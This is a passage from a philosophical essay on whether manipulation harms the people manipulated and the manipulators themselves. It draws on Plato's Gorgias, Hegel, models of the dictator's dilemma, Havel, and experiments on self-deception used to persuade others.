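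On a desire-based theory, whether Tonya was harmed depends on what she wants. Most people want to know the truth about someone they have lived with, and they don't want their friends to plant evidence for them to find. If Tonya is like most people, planting the photograph thwarted those wants, even though she never found out.

People's reactions to discovering a trick seem to support this. If Tonya learned about the cousin, she would probably be hurt, and it is natural to think she would be hurt because Irving had already done something bad to her. It would be odd if the trick became bad only when she heard about it. *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (Dowding and Oprea 2024) develops a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. One could look for hidden harm similarly, by asking how the target would react if she knew everything. But this only shows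 what she would mind. Tonya might laugh and thank Irving, and then her reaction would be no evidence of harm.

Objective-list theorists can say that the trick harmed her whatever her reaction, provided that it deprived her of something on the list. They need independent reasons for whatever they put on the list, because simply adding "not being manipulated" would be no better than building the harm into the definition of manipulation.

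### Loss of autonomy

The most popular explanation is that Tonya has lost autonomy. To show that the loss harmed her as well as wronging her, defenders of this explanation need to add either that she wants to run her own life or that running it is good for her whether she wants to or not.

Irving's trick is an awkward case for them, because it helped Tonya stick to her own decision. Noggle gives a similar example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up careers for her and makes her better at examining her own views. It would still have been better for Irving to find an honest way to help, which suggests that something was wrong with the trick and counts against the reply that such manipulation isn't wrong at all. Noggle thinks it may be more plausible to say that the trick briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy but enhanced it overall. If autonomy is good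 for her, the trick would then have harmed her in one respect while benefiting her on balance, as the target thesis requires.

Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in Politics* that nudges may be undesirable on balance when they involve manipulation that undermines autonomy, even if they benefit the people they influence. This makes sense only if autonomy has some value besides those benefits, but it leaves open whether autonomy has that value for the person nudged.

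In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. Her first argument is that manipulation leaves the target able to choose, and usually relies on the target's choice. Irving, for example, didn't lock Tonya in but left a photograph lying around and waited for her to decide.

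Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject manipulative influence. She thinks manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may require it. Someone who waits a day to answer a message to avoid seeming too keen is managing another person's feelings, and few people would enjoy a courtship that relied only on rational argument.

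The philosopher Joseph Raz has a possible answer to the first argument. He agrees that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options, but he says that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Noggle adds that false beliefs seem to reduce autonomy in at least one sense, because they make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This applies to Othello but not to Tonya, whose false belief made her more able to achieve her chosen end. Anyone who thinks that she lost autonomy must hold, with Raz, that reaching a decision in a bad way is a loss even if the decision is right and her own.

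Noggle replies to the example of courtship by suggesting that manipulation is not wrongful if an autonomous person would consent to it. This seems right, but such manipulation could still be harmful, since people can consent to things that injure them, as boxers do.

Cohen goes further than Buss and denies that manipulation is even pro tanto bad, because something so indispensable to a good human life can't plausibly be bad in itself. But a thing can be indispensable and still do some harm each time, as some medicines do through their side effects. Anyone who defends the target thesis this way must identify the harm that manipulation does to its target, which is difficult. Suppose a host puts a shy guest at ease by pretending that he, too, has forgotten everyone's name. The guest ends up with a false belief about the host's memory, but it is hard to think of anything else the guest has lost.

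### Treating her as a device

Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason suits him as well as a good one if it moves the target. Thomas Hill finds a related idea in Kant, for whom respecting people includes trying to reason with them rather than manipulating them by nonrational techniques. Noggle warns that following Kant too closely may leave cold argument as the only acceptable way to influence anyone. That would rule out even the honest Irving's appeal to Tonya's feelings when he reminds her how frightened she used to be.

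This explanation identifies a wrong, because it concerns how Irving treated Tonya and not how her life went afterwards. It could also identify a harm if having a friend who treats her this way is bad for her. It may be, because she thinks Irving is open with her about serious matters, and he is not. If she wants friends who are open with her, or if honest friendship is good for people whatever they want, her life lacks something she believes it has.

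Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and that these terms vary between relationships. This would explain why Tonya seems to lose more if a friend tricks her than if a kitchen salesman does. But it also implies that some targets lose nothing in this way. For example, if a stranger manipulates Tonya once on a train, they have no friendship to damage.

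Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks that a manipulator takes over the target's ability to act for reasons and turns it against itself, so that it serves the manipulator's ends. One might object that Irving's trick served Tonya's ends and not his. Renzo replies that even a benevolent manipulator imposes the end that the target should achieve her goal, and doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

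Renzo's reply is convincing that Tonya was wronged, but less convincing that she was harmed. The phrase "against itself" suggests damage, yet Tonya's reasoning led her to do what she had already decided to do. His remaining point is that a manipulated person may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Tonya had good reason to leave her partner because he abused her, but she left because she thought he was unfaithful.

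This could affect how well Tonya's life goes if achievement is good for people. It takes courage to leave an abuser after facing up to what he is, and a year later she may be proud of something she didn't quite do. A desire theorist could agree that she has lost something if she wanted to leave because she had faced up to what he is, but a hedonist couldn't, because her pride feels the same either way.

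### Leading her into a mistake

On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and mistakes are bad. This looks more like an account of harm, since mistakes are normally bad for the people who make them. The harm also doesn't depend on the manipulator's attitude. If an honest friend had thought the cousin was a lover and shown Tonya the same photograph, Tonya would have made the same mistake.

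In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle reports two worries about his account. Targets often experience manipulation as a violation, which the badness of a mistake may not explain, and Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is bad about wrongful manipulation. Neither worry is a serious problem if mistakes are meant to explain only the harm. A person can be harmed without feeling violated, or without feeling anything at all.

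Lucky mistakes are a bigger problem. Mistakes are usually bad because of what they lead to, but Tonya's mistake kept her safe. It harmed her only if a false belief about something important is bad for her in itself, either because knowledge is good for people or because she wants to know the truth.

The Mistake Account has an odder result if Irving uses pressure. Suppose he tells Tonya that their friendship is over if she goes back, and he means it. She stays away because she can't face losing him. According to Noggle, manipulative pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment. But Tonya's better judgment was to stay away, and the threat kept her from acting against it. Either the threat was not manipulation or it was manipulation without a mistake, and in both cases the harm can't consist in a mistake because she didn't make one.

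In the photograph story, Tonya's mistake is stipulated to have no further harmful effects, but few mistakes are so self-contained. In ordinary life, if she thought infidelity was her partner's great fault, she might go back to him when he introduced her to his cousin, or choose her next partner for his loyalty and overlook his temper. A hedonist could take these risks into account.

### Displacing the person who knows most

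Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason is that it replaces people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders. People probably know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. He thinks the same is true of lies and paternalistic coercion, and that Kantians and welfarists should therefore agree that manipulation is wrong.

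The Kantian ground identifies a wrong, but doesn't by itself show that anyone's life goes worse. The welfarist ground is about harm and doesn't depend on any particular theory of well-being. Even a hedonist can accept that people are usually the best judges of what they will enjoy.

But the welfarist argument shows only that manipulation is likely to harm people. Irving was right about Tonya, but he might have misread the situation. She might have been going back for just ten minutes to fetch her passport, and the photograph would then have made her leave it behind. Someone who secretly bets a friend's savings on a horse takes a terrible risk with her money, but if the horse wins, he hasn't made her poorer. The argument is also weaker when the manipulator knows more than the target, as a doctor may about a drug, or when he prevents a choice that the target had already decided against.

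Sunstein also proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for the law if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. He applies the right to areas ranging from artificial intelligence to "sludge", which means making something needlessly difficult to discourage people from doing it. The welfarist ground suits this purpose well because a legislator can reasonably act on what usually happens, but we can't use it to determine whether Irving harmed Tonya.

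### Whether other rights explain everything

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. On her Reductive View, it is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the target has against interference. She supports this with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without seeming to do anything wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make him willing to pay more for a sweater. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing cautiously, and he starts taking bad risks. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) quotes and criticises Gibert's view.

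Gibert's conclusion is about wrongs rather than harms, so someone who thinks manipulation harms its targets could accept it. Her cases are still a problem for that view. If worse reasoning were bad for people in itself, we might expect to feel at least slightly uneasy about causing it for profit or to win a game. The customer does lose some money, which is an ordinary harm, but the taunted player loses nothing obvious except some points.

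Parmer replies that the tactics in most of these cases are more controversial than Gibert suggests. Even if they are permissible, that may be because of the conventions of competitive activities, so manipulation could still be wrong by default. Gibert also needs to explain why people so often complain about manipulation itself if it is never what makes an act wrong.

Gibert and Parmer also disagree about a case in which Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert suggests that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc and doubts that any theory of rights could forbid misleading people but permit manipulating them.

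This criticism seems fair, but the case also suggests that harm may help explain the rights on which Gibert relies. One obvious reason Tom should have a right not to be misled is that false beliefs tend to deprive people of things they care about, and Tom may miss a relationship he would have enjoyed. Losing a chance with Sue is an ordinary loss, though, and Irving's photograph caused Tonya no such loss.

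In another of Gibert's cases, a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. She points out that nobody owes the man an apology. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is wrong by default. He may have forfeited the right that would otherwise protect him.

Noggle's case of the interrogator and the terrorist raises the same issue. One could say that the manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, outweighed by the lives saved. Or one could say that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that it doesn't apply to terrorists with bombs. On the second view, the interrogator would have no moral reason even to prefer an honest method that would work as well. Marcia Baron has defended a view that combines the two, on which the presumption sometimes doesn't apply and is sometimes outweighed.

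These cases matter a great deal to whether manipulation is always wrong, but they don't refute the claim that it always harms its target. Prison harms a guilty man even if he deserves it. Likewise, if manipulation harms people, it harms a terrorist who is manipulated into revealing where a bomb is, even though saving the lives at risk matters more. The case doesn't support the claim either, because the terrorist would lose her plan and her freedom however the interrogator learned where the bomb was.

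### If autonomy is good only for those who value it

If autonomy is good for people only when they value it, the claim that manipulation always harms its target is very hard to defend. The shy guest had a better evening, never found out about the host's pretence and wouldn't have minded it. His false belief was about something unimportant, so the pretence harmed him only if every false belief is bad for the person who holds it.

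If a desire-based theory is right, a weaker thesis is true of most people. They want to know the truth about those close to them and want their friends to be honest with them, so a trick that thwarts these desires harms them in one respect, even if they benefit on balance and never notice. It doesn't harm anyone who really has no such desires. Objective-list theorists who count knowledge or honest friendship as good for everyone can say that it harms that person too, but they have to defend the list. And there is no lack of knowledge or honesty when Irving openly threatens to end the friendship.

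Some manipulation does harm people who don't mind it, and showing this takes much less theory. To pursue almost any goal, people need to be able to tell what is true and decide what to do about it, just as they need health in Feinberg's scheme. Noggle notes that gaslighting, which makes someone doubt her own judgment, and "negging", which makes her feel bad about herself, may leave people more vulnerable to further manipulation.

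If Irving gaslights Tonya for long enough, she will be worse at getting what she wants, learning the truth and avoiding misery. This leaves her worse off even if she doesn't value autonomy and is grateful to have him decide everything, just as failing eyesight leaves someone worse off even if she likes having others read to her. A hedonist would count the damage as harm only if it eventually made her feel worse. It probably will, since Irving may be wrong or may leave. The photograph did no such damage, because Tonya's judgment was just as good after she found it.

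Noggle reports a criticism by Sarah Skwire that should also caution anyone who claims that contented people have been harmed. She accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of seeing manipulation in sales practices because they thought consumers' choices were irrational, and of showing contempt for people poorer than themselves. If manipulation has damaged someone's judgment, there should be better evidence of it than an observer's disapproval. For example, a woman whose husband has spent years making her doubt herself may ask him which coat to wear, and believe him when he says it is dry even though she can see the rain.

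## Manipulators who depend on those they manipulate

A husband who has taught his wife to doubt herself also harms himself in a small way. If he asks her whether it is raining, she will repeat what he has already told her, so he can't learn about the weather from her. One reading of the claim that manipulators are themselves manipulated starts from this kind of dependence on the target. A manipulator needs his targets to keep responding as he wants, and he may have to change himself to suit them. He may also want something from them that manipulation can't get, or stop finding out what they really think.

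### Power and getting what one wants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates calls rhetoric, the skill of swaying juries and assemblies, a part of flattery, because orators aim to please an audience without considering what is good for it. Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, protests that orators are as powerful as tyrants, who kill, rob or exile anyone they please. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do what seems best to them but not what they want.

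This sounds like a play on words, but Socrates has an argument for it:

1. When people do one thing for the sake of another, what they want is the other thing. A patient who drinks a foul medicine wants health, not the drink.
2. Orators and tyrants kill or exile people for the sake of some good they expect to get from it.
3. So if exiling a rival does an orator no good, he has done what seemed best to him but not what he wanted.
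4. Power, as Polus agrees, is something good for the person who has it.
5. So an orator who can exile anyone, but is wrong about what is good for him, does not have great power.

Even if every step is sound, the conclusion applies to anyone who makes mistakes about his own good, including a farmer who plants the wrong crop. To apply it to manipulators in particular, we need a reason to think they are especially likely to make such mistakes. Socrates' reason is that doing injustice is the greatest evil for the person who does it, worse even than suffering it. That won't persuade anyone who agrees with Feinberg that a man can be both evil and well off, so a better reason would not assume that vice is a harm.

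### Becoming like the crowd

Socrates' last opponent is Callicles, an ambitious politician. Socrates teases him for having two loves, the Athenian people (the *demos*) and a handsome young man named Demos, and for being unable to contradict either. When the assembly rejects something Callicles has said, he adopts its opinion.

Later Socrates describes how a young man might become safe and powerful under a tyrant. The tyrant fears his betters and despises his inferiors, so the only friend he can have is someone of the same character who is willing to obey him. The young man must therefore train himself to feel joy and sorrow at the same things as his master. Socrates thinks that Callicles is in the same position with the Athenians:

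1. To gain power over people by pleasing them, one has to win their affection.
2. People feel affection for those who are like them, and merely imitating them isn't enough.
3. So anyone who gains power this way must become like the people he gains it from.
4. If they are bad, he becomes bad too, which is the greatest evil that could happen to him.

The second premise is doubtful, and Callicles is evidence against it. He tells Socrates that the weak majority made the laws to hold down their betters, which he could hardly say in the assembly. A. Scholtz, who revised and annotated the translation, remarks that Callicles presents himself as a committed democrat but in his heart despises the people. He seems to have flattered the people without coming to share their nature.

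A milder claim is more plausible. Callicles can keep his opinions only by leaving them out of his speeches, so he can't use his influence over the Athenians for anything the assembly doesn't already favour.

Adapting to others is not bad in itself. Socrates admits that his own words echo philosophy, but he doesn't mind, because the positions of philosophy don't change from one day to the next as those of crowds do. A good teacher adapts to her pupils by changing her explanation when they don't follow, but she keeps the same answer. An orator who will say whatever persuades his audience has to let them determine both what he claims and how he explains it.

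Pleasing a crowd doesn't guarantee safety. Socrates recalls that the Athenians convicted Pericles, their most celebrated leader, of theft at the end of his life. He compares Pericles to a keeper who is given gentle animals and teaches them to kick. The comparison is harsh, since crowds also turn on people who never flattered them, as the Athenians later did on Socrates.

### Goods that people have to give freely

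Some things are worth much less to us if we get them by controlling the person who gives them. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel made a famous argument of this kind in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). He imagines two self-conscious beings who each want the other to recognise them as independent. They fight to the death, each risking its life to prove that it is more than a living thing. But a dead opponent can't recognise anyone, so one of them, the bondsman, gives in and works for the other, the lord.

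The bondsman recognises the lord, but Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". He argues that recognition gives us what we want only if it comes from someone independent, whom we recognise in turn. Since dominating someone makes her dependent, the lord's victory prevents him from getting the recognition he was fighting for.

Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, notes that scholars disagree about whether the chapter concerns social practices. Some think the lord and bondsman only illustrate logical categories. The argument is worth considering whatever Hegel meant by it, but it doesn't transfer directly to manipulation, because the bondsman is coerced into obeying by his fear of death.

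Unlike the bondsman, a manipulated admirer can be sincere in her admiration. Suppose a man wins a woman's love by pretending to share her religion and to have lost a brother, as she has. She means everything she says to him, but the man she loves is largely made up. If he wanted her to love him as he is, he has failed, however happy they both are. Someone whose only trick is to wait a day before answering a message can still be loved as he is, because the delay explains so little of the love.

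In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) retells a story about respect from the Roman biographer Suetonius. The emperor Nero was most proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize. He gave their delegates the first audience of the day and invited them to private dinners, where some of them begged him to sing. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

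A prize is evidence of skill only if the judges might have given it to somebody else. But Nero enjoyed his prizes, and a hedonist would say that he lost nothing. If a person's good depends on getting what they want, he lost something only if he wanted to be a good musician and not just to hear applause. Similarly, if a manipulator doesn't want anyone to love him as he is, he loses nothing by making such love impossible, unless it is good for people whether or not they want it.

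### Losing track of what people think

Wintrobe tells the story to introduce a wider problem, which he calls the dictator's dilemma. A dictator can't know whether his subjects worship him sincerely or because he commands it. The more he threatens them, the more they fear saying anything that might displease him. So he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe concludes that the greater a dictator's power, the more reason he has to be afraid.

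Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In 1968, tens of thousands of people cheered him in a Bucharest square when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989 he spoke there again, expecting support, but the crowd jeered. He was visibly shocked, and within four days he was dead.

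Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how a ruler's support can vanish so suddenly. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. In his model, a person's private preference is a number x, from 0 if she fully agrees with the government to 1 if she fully agrees with the opposition. S is the share of public support that she expects the opposition to have. She sides with the opposition in public if

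F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the social reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows as its side gains support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one.

When S is small, even people who hate the government may cheer it. If a minor event raises S slightly, a few of those who hate the government most change sides, which raises S further and brings over people who hate it less. A government can therefore look secure until shortly before it falls. Two days before the Russian monarchy collapsed in 1917, the Tsarina called the strikers hooligans and thought that very cold weather would probably have kept them at home. In June 1978 the Shah of Iran still believed that the demonstrators against him were a fanatical fringe.

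But Kuran shows that the rulers' enemies were surprised too. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, predicted that people his age would die before the revolution came. Falsified preferences hid the rulers' weakness from people who would have exploited it, and so may have kept the rulers in power longer.

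The model built by Gehlbach and colleagues takes this into account. A ruler and an opposition both see whether the public appears to support him, but neither knows whether the support is real. A popular ruler always appears to have support, and an unpopular one appears to have it with a probability q that rises with repression. If p is the chance that he is popular before anyone sees the crowd, then the chance after it cheers is

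p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of being popular, and crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If they cheer an unpopular ruler only one time in ten, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to about 81%. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler nine times in ten, cheering raises the chance only to about 32%.

Repression also makes it cheaper for the ruler to mobilise his security forces, because they are already on the payroll. If the regime is only mildly repressive, cheering convinces the opposition, so it doesn't challenge him and he faces no dilemma. If it is very repressive, cheering convinces nobody, and he mobilises whether or not there is a threat. At moderate levels, if he was unlikely to be popular in the first place, he gambles that the cheering is genuine while the opposition gambles that it isn't, and sometimes he loses, as Ceaușescu did.

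So a more powerful dictator isn't always less secure. In the model, a very repressive ruler survives, though he may pay for forces he didn't need. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that a dictator can ease the dilemma by holding semicompetitive elections, which allow some real opposition. When he wins, the opposition doesn't challenge him, even though he owes some of his victories to fraud. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), adds that, paradoxically, manipulating information in this way can allow more repression.

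These results make dictators poor evidence that manipulation backfires. Their subjects stay silent mostly out of fear, so the resulting harm to the dictator comes from coercion. The managed election is closer to manipulation, and it helps the ruler.

Manipulation can still deprive the manipulator of information. If his targets notice what he is doing, they become guarded. Once Tonya realises that Irving uses whatever she confides in him to make her feel guilty, she will confide less. If they don't notice, they go on speaking sincerely, but some of what they say is what he led them to believe. A minister who has misled the public about a war will learn from opinion polls how well his campaign worked, but he won't learn anything about the war.

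The minister can allow for this if he remembers what he made up and has other sources. He is worse off if he has also misled his advisers, or has chosen them because they agree with him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* provides a convincing reason, which *Gorgias* lacked, to think that powerful people often fail to get what they want, and it assumes nothing about vice. In its model, repression raises a dictator's future stakes, so he values loyalty more than competence, and repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. This harm again comes from repression, but a manager who manipulates his staff into agreeing with him could make the same mistake without threatening anyone.

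### Captive to its own lies

Havel (1978), a dissident in communist Czechoslovakia, argues in *The Power of the Powerless* that the regime controlled its rulers as well as its subjects. His best-known example is a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan, but refusing to display it could get him into trouble. A woman who passes the shop doesn't notice it, though she may have hung a similar slogan at her office an hour earlier. Each slogan helps to make the other seem normal and necessary, so the greengrocer and the woman make each other obey.

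Havel argues that a regime based on lies can't allow open exceptions, because one person who stops pretending shows everyone else that they are pretending. The regime is therefore "captive to its own lies" and has to falsify everything, including its statistics and its past. He also argues that only people who keep up the pretence can enter the hierarchy and stay there. Someone with an independent will has to hide it to get in, and then either gives it up gradually or loses his place. Havel concludes that prime ministers are unfree too, and more deeply involved than greengrocers. He thinks that even Alexander Dubček's reforming leadership lost control in 1968 partly because its members could never get completely free of the world of appearances.

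The premise that only conformists can enter the hierarchy weakens the case that lying harmed the rulers. Such a hierarchy would produce conformist prime ministers even if lying had never changed anyone's character. Havel's remark about Dubček is better evidence that lying changes people, but it is one dissident's opinion of a complicated defeat.

Krása (2021) argues in *Two Concepts of a Lie* that Havel uses the word "lie" for two things, deliberate pretence and seduction by consumerist values. A prime minister who deliberately pretends knows what he is doing, and if he does it to keep his post, he is responding to a threat. One who has come to care mainly about his country house is better described as manipulated, but he could have come to care about it just as easily without ever lying to anyone.

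### Manipulated or only constrained

Someone can depend on other people without being manipulated by them. For example, an honest shoe salesman who notices that his customers like to talk about football may start reading the match reports every morning. His customers have changed how he spends his time, but they haven't manipulated him. Their tastes give him a reason to read about football, and he responds to it.

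Callicles is in the salesman's position when he drops a proposal because it would lose him support. If applause slowly changes his beliefs without his noticing, that looks more like manipulation, since the influence works without regard to his reasons. But the Athenians applaud because they are pleased, not to change his mind. Even on the account that allows manipulation without intention, the applause would count only if it existed partly because it bypassed his judgment, and presumably it doesn't.

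The Greek delegates, by contrast, almost certainly did manipulate Nero. They knew what he was vain about, and flattering him got them audiences and dinners. But they flattered him because he was vain and powerful, and they would have had the same motive if he had never manipulated anyone. The story therefore doesn't show that Nero's manipulation of others caused anyone to manipulate him.

A more ordinary case does show how that could happen. Irving's sulks work because Tonya pays close attention to his moods. After a few years she has learned that he will agree to almost anything if she praises him just as he is coming out of a sulk, and she starts to time her requests accordingly. She probably wouldn't have learned this if he had reasoned with her. His own manipulation has led to him being literally manipulated. But the outcome depends on Tonya, and a more trusting or more frightened woman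 might never try it.

### The first manipulator and the circle

In a finite history, not every manipulator can have become one because another manipulator had already manipulated him. Somebody must have been the first, and there was no earlier manipulator to make him one. This rules out one version of the claim that every manipulator is also manipulated.

Even if there was no precise first manipulator, just as there was no precise first mammal, that wouldn't save the claim that one manipulator makes another. If manipulation emerged by degrees, the earliest clear cases came from behaviour that was only doubtfully manipulative, not from earlier clear cases. The claim could survive if impersonal conditions can manipulate people without a manipulator, but then it would no longer say that manipulators are made by other manipulators.

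In another version, the claim is only that every manipulator is currently being manipulated by someone else. This doesn't lead to a contradiction, but in a finite group it does require a circle. Irving's boss might be manipulating him, for example. She is then a manipulator too, so someone else must be manipulating her. Because the group is finite, following this chain must eventually lead back to someone already in it. If the boss and her husband manipulate each other, they form a circle that doesn't have to include Irving.

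Couples who trade sulks and guilt trips do form such circles, and Havel's greengrocer and office worker form something similar, though neither intends to influence the other. But the claim requires far too many of these circles. It implies that if two people are alone on an island and one manipulates the other, the victim must be manipulating him back. A victim who simply believed a lie need not be manipulating anyone. Nor does anyone in *Othello* seem to be manipulating Iago.

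The even weaker claim that every manipulator is manipulated at some point in his life is probably true, but only because nearly everyone is, including people who have never manipulated anybody.

### The swindler who leaves

A man at a railway station sells a tourist a ticket to a concert that isn't taking place. He wants only the money, and he takes the next train out. Nobody catches him, and he never does anything like it again.

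Depending on the tourist didn't harm the swindler. He had to be charming for ten minutes, but that didn't change his character. Unlike love or respect, money is worth the same to him however he got it. He doesn't need to know what the tourist really thinks of him, and he won't be there when the tourist finds out. Socrates would say that the swindler harmed himself by acting unjustly, but that again assumes what Feinberg denies.

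Someone who makes a career of manipulating strangers needs a supply of people who trust him, but no particular stranger matters to him, so he can still avoid most of the harm that manipulation does to manipulators. That harm falls mainly on people who keep manipulating those they rely on, such as a husband who manipulates his wife or a manager who manipulates his staff. They are less likely to hear the truth, and if they want to be loved or respected for what they are, they are less likely to get that. There are many exceptions, and these effects usually don't mean that anyone is manipulating them in return.

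The loss of information comes closest to being an objective harm, because people need to know the truth for almost anything they might want to do. A husband who wants only obedience from his wife may not miss her respect, but if she no longer trusts her own senses, she won't warn him that the car's brakes sound wrong.

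## Evidence on whether manipulators mislead themselves

A manipulator may come to believe his own story, and so lose track of the truth even when nobody hides it from him. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1971) thought something like this had happened to the American officials who planned the Vietnam War. Her essay *Lying in Politics*, in The New York Review of Books, is about the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of decisions on Vietnam that newspapers had just published. She wrote that the history's forty-seven volumes could engulf a reader in "lying statements of all sorts, deceptions as well as self-deceptions".

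The deceptions included phony body counts and doctored damage reports. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Lying and Politics* notes that these were public knowledge before the Papers appeared, and that the lesson Arendt drew was how easily highly intelligent problem solvers could convince themselves. Kirkus's review of the 1972 book that reprinted the essay highlights her observation that the policy makers had remarkably accurate intelligence reports but consistently failed to use them. They were therefore unlike a ruler whose subjects are too frightened to tell him anything.

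One war can't show whether misleading the public caused the officials to mislead themselves, though. They may have told the public that things were going well until they believed it themselves. Or ideology may have misled them from the start, so that they passed their own mistakes on to the public. Only the first explanation supports the thesis that manipulating other people harms the manipulator, because in the second the officials would have deceived themselves even if they had told the public nothing.

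### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because it helps them to deceive others. He made the suggestion in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, and worked it out much later with a psychologist, in von Hippel and Trivers (2011), *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

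1. Conscious lying is hard work, and it produces signs, such as nervousness, that other people can learn to spot.
2. Someone who believes what he says doesn't produce these signs, and he doesn't have to keep two versions of events in his head.
3. If the story turns out to be false, people punish an honest mistake less than a lie.
4. So evolution would have favoured people who tend to believe whatever they need others to believe.

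The more common explanation is that people flatter themselves because it feels good. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* gives the evolutionary reply that feeling good does not by itself help people survive or reproduce. Trivers's explanation, unlike the usual one, predicts that people will deceive themselves more when they have somebody to persuade.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can literally deceive himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes. A self-deceiver would have to believe that something is false while also believing that it is true. And if he intended to deceive himself, he would know what he was doing, which should make the deception fail. These are real problems for anyone who models self-deception on lying to another person. But a person can believe a convenient story against the evidence without intending to deceive himself.

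The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier objects for a different reason. He told Scientific American that the concept of self-deception is misleading, because no part of us sets out to fool another part, and that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. In his work with Dan Sperber, he argues that we reason largely to persuade other people, so we think mostly of arguments for our own side, and our beliefs then shift toward those arguments. On this view, we persuade ourselves as a by-product of arguing rather than to hide lies.

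A manipulator ends up with the same false belief on either theory, but Mercier's gives less reason to expect him to be worse affected than an honest person who argues just as hard.

### Looking only until one likes the answer

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested the idea by asking 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. They promised a bonus that depended on how well the speech worked. Some had to make Mark likable, some had to make him unlikable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they had formed.

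Participants learned about Mark by watching short videos, and they could stop after any of them. In one order, he began by recycling and returning a lost wallet, and ended by catcalling and punching a friend. In the other order, the bad behaviour came first. Participants assigned to write essays making him likable stopped sooner if they had seen the good videos first. They also came to think better of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The pattern was similar but reversed for those assigned to make him look bad.

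The experiment is good evidence that a reason to persuade can affect when people stop gathering information. It is weaker evidence that believing the story made the essays better, because the experimenters randomly assigned the goals and the order of the videos but not the beliefs. A writer who watched only the good videos also had favorable details to use, such as the wallets and recycling bins, and might have written a better essay whatever she privately thought of Mark.

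It is also debatable whether she deceived herself. Her opinion fitted the videos she had seen, but she forgot that she had stopped watching when it suited her, and mistakenly treated them as a fair sample. A salesman could make the same mistake if he reads the good reviews of his product because he needs to quote them, and never gets round to reading the others.

### Persuading an employer

A harder test is whether people change their beliefs before gathering any new evidence. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people in a Munich laboratory ten minutes to solve fifteen reasoning puzzles. They then told half the participants that they could each earn €15 later by convincing other participants, acting as "employers", that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of a randomly chosen group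 of four, with a prize for accurate answers.

Half of the participants must be in the top two of their group, so accurate answers would average 50%. People who knew nothing about the employers averaged 57.8%, and people who expected to face them averaged 62.0%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is small (0.23 of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It is no longer significant at the 5% level if one leaves out a single person in the control group, who put their chances of being in the top two at 5%.

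That result would be weak on its own, but Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated this part of the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. With the two samples combined, the effect is about 0.31 of a standard deviation. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who expected to persuade employers would be more confident than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

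Confident people may be persuasive for other reasons, such as charm, so the second half of the experiment used chance to vary confidence. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball drawn from a virtual urn of twenty. For someone in the top two, fifteen balls were black and five were red, and for everyone else the numbers were reversed. A black ball therefore suggested a place in the top two, but the color drawn was misleading a quarter of the time, so some people became more confident by luck. Each contestant then sat opposite an employer and stated his or her chances of being in the top two in a single sentence.

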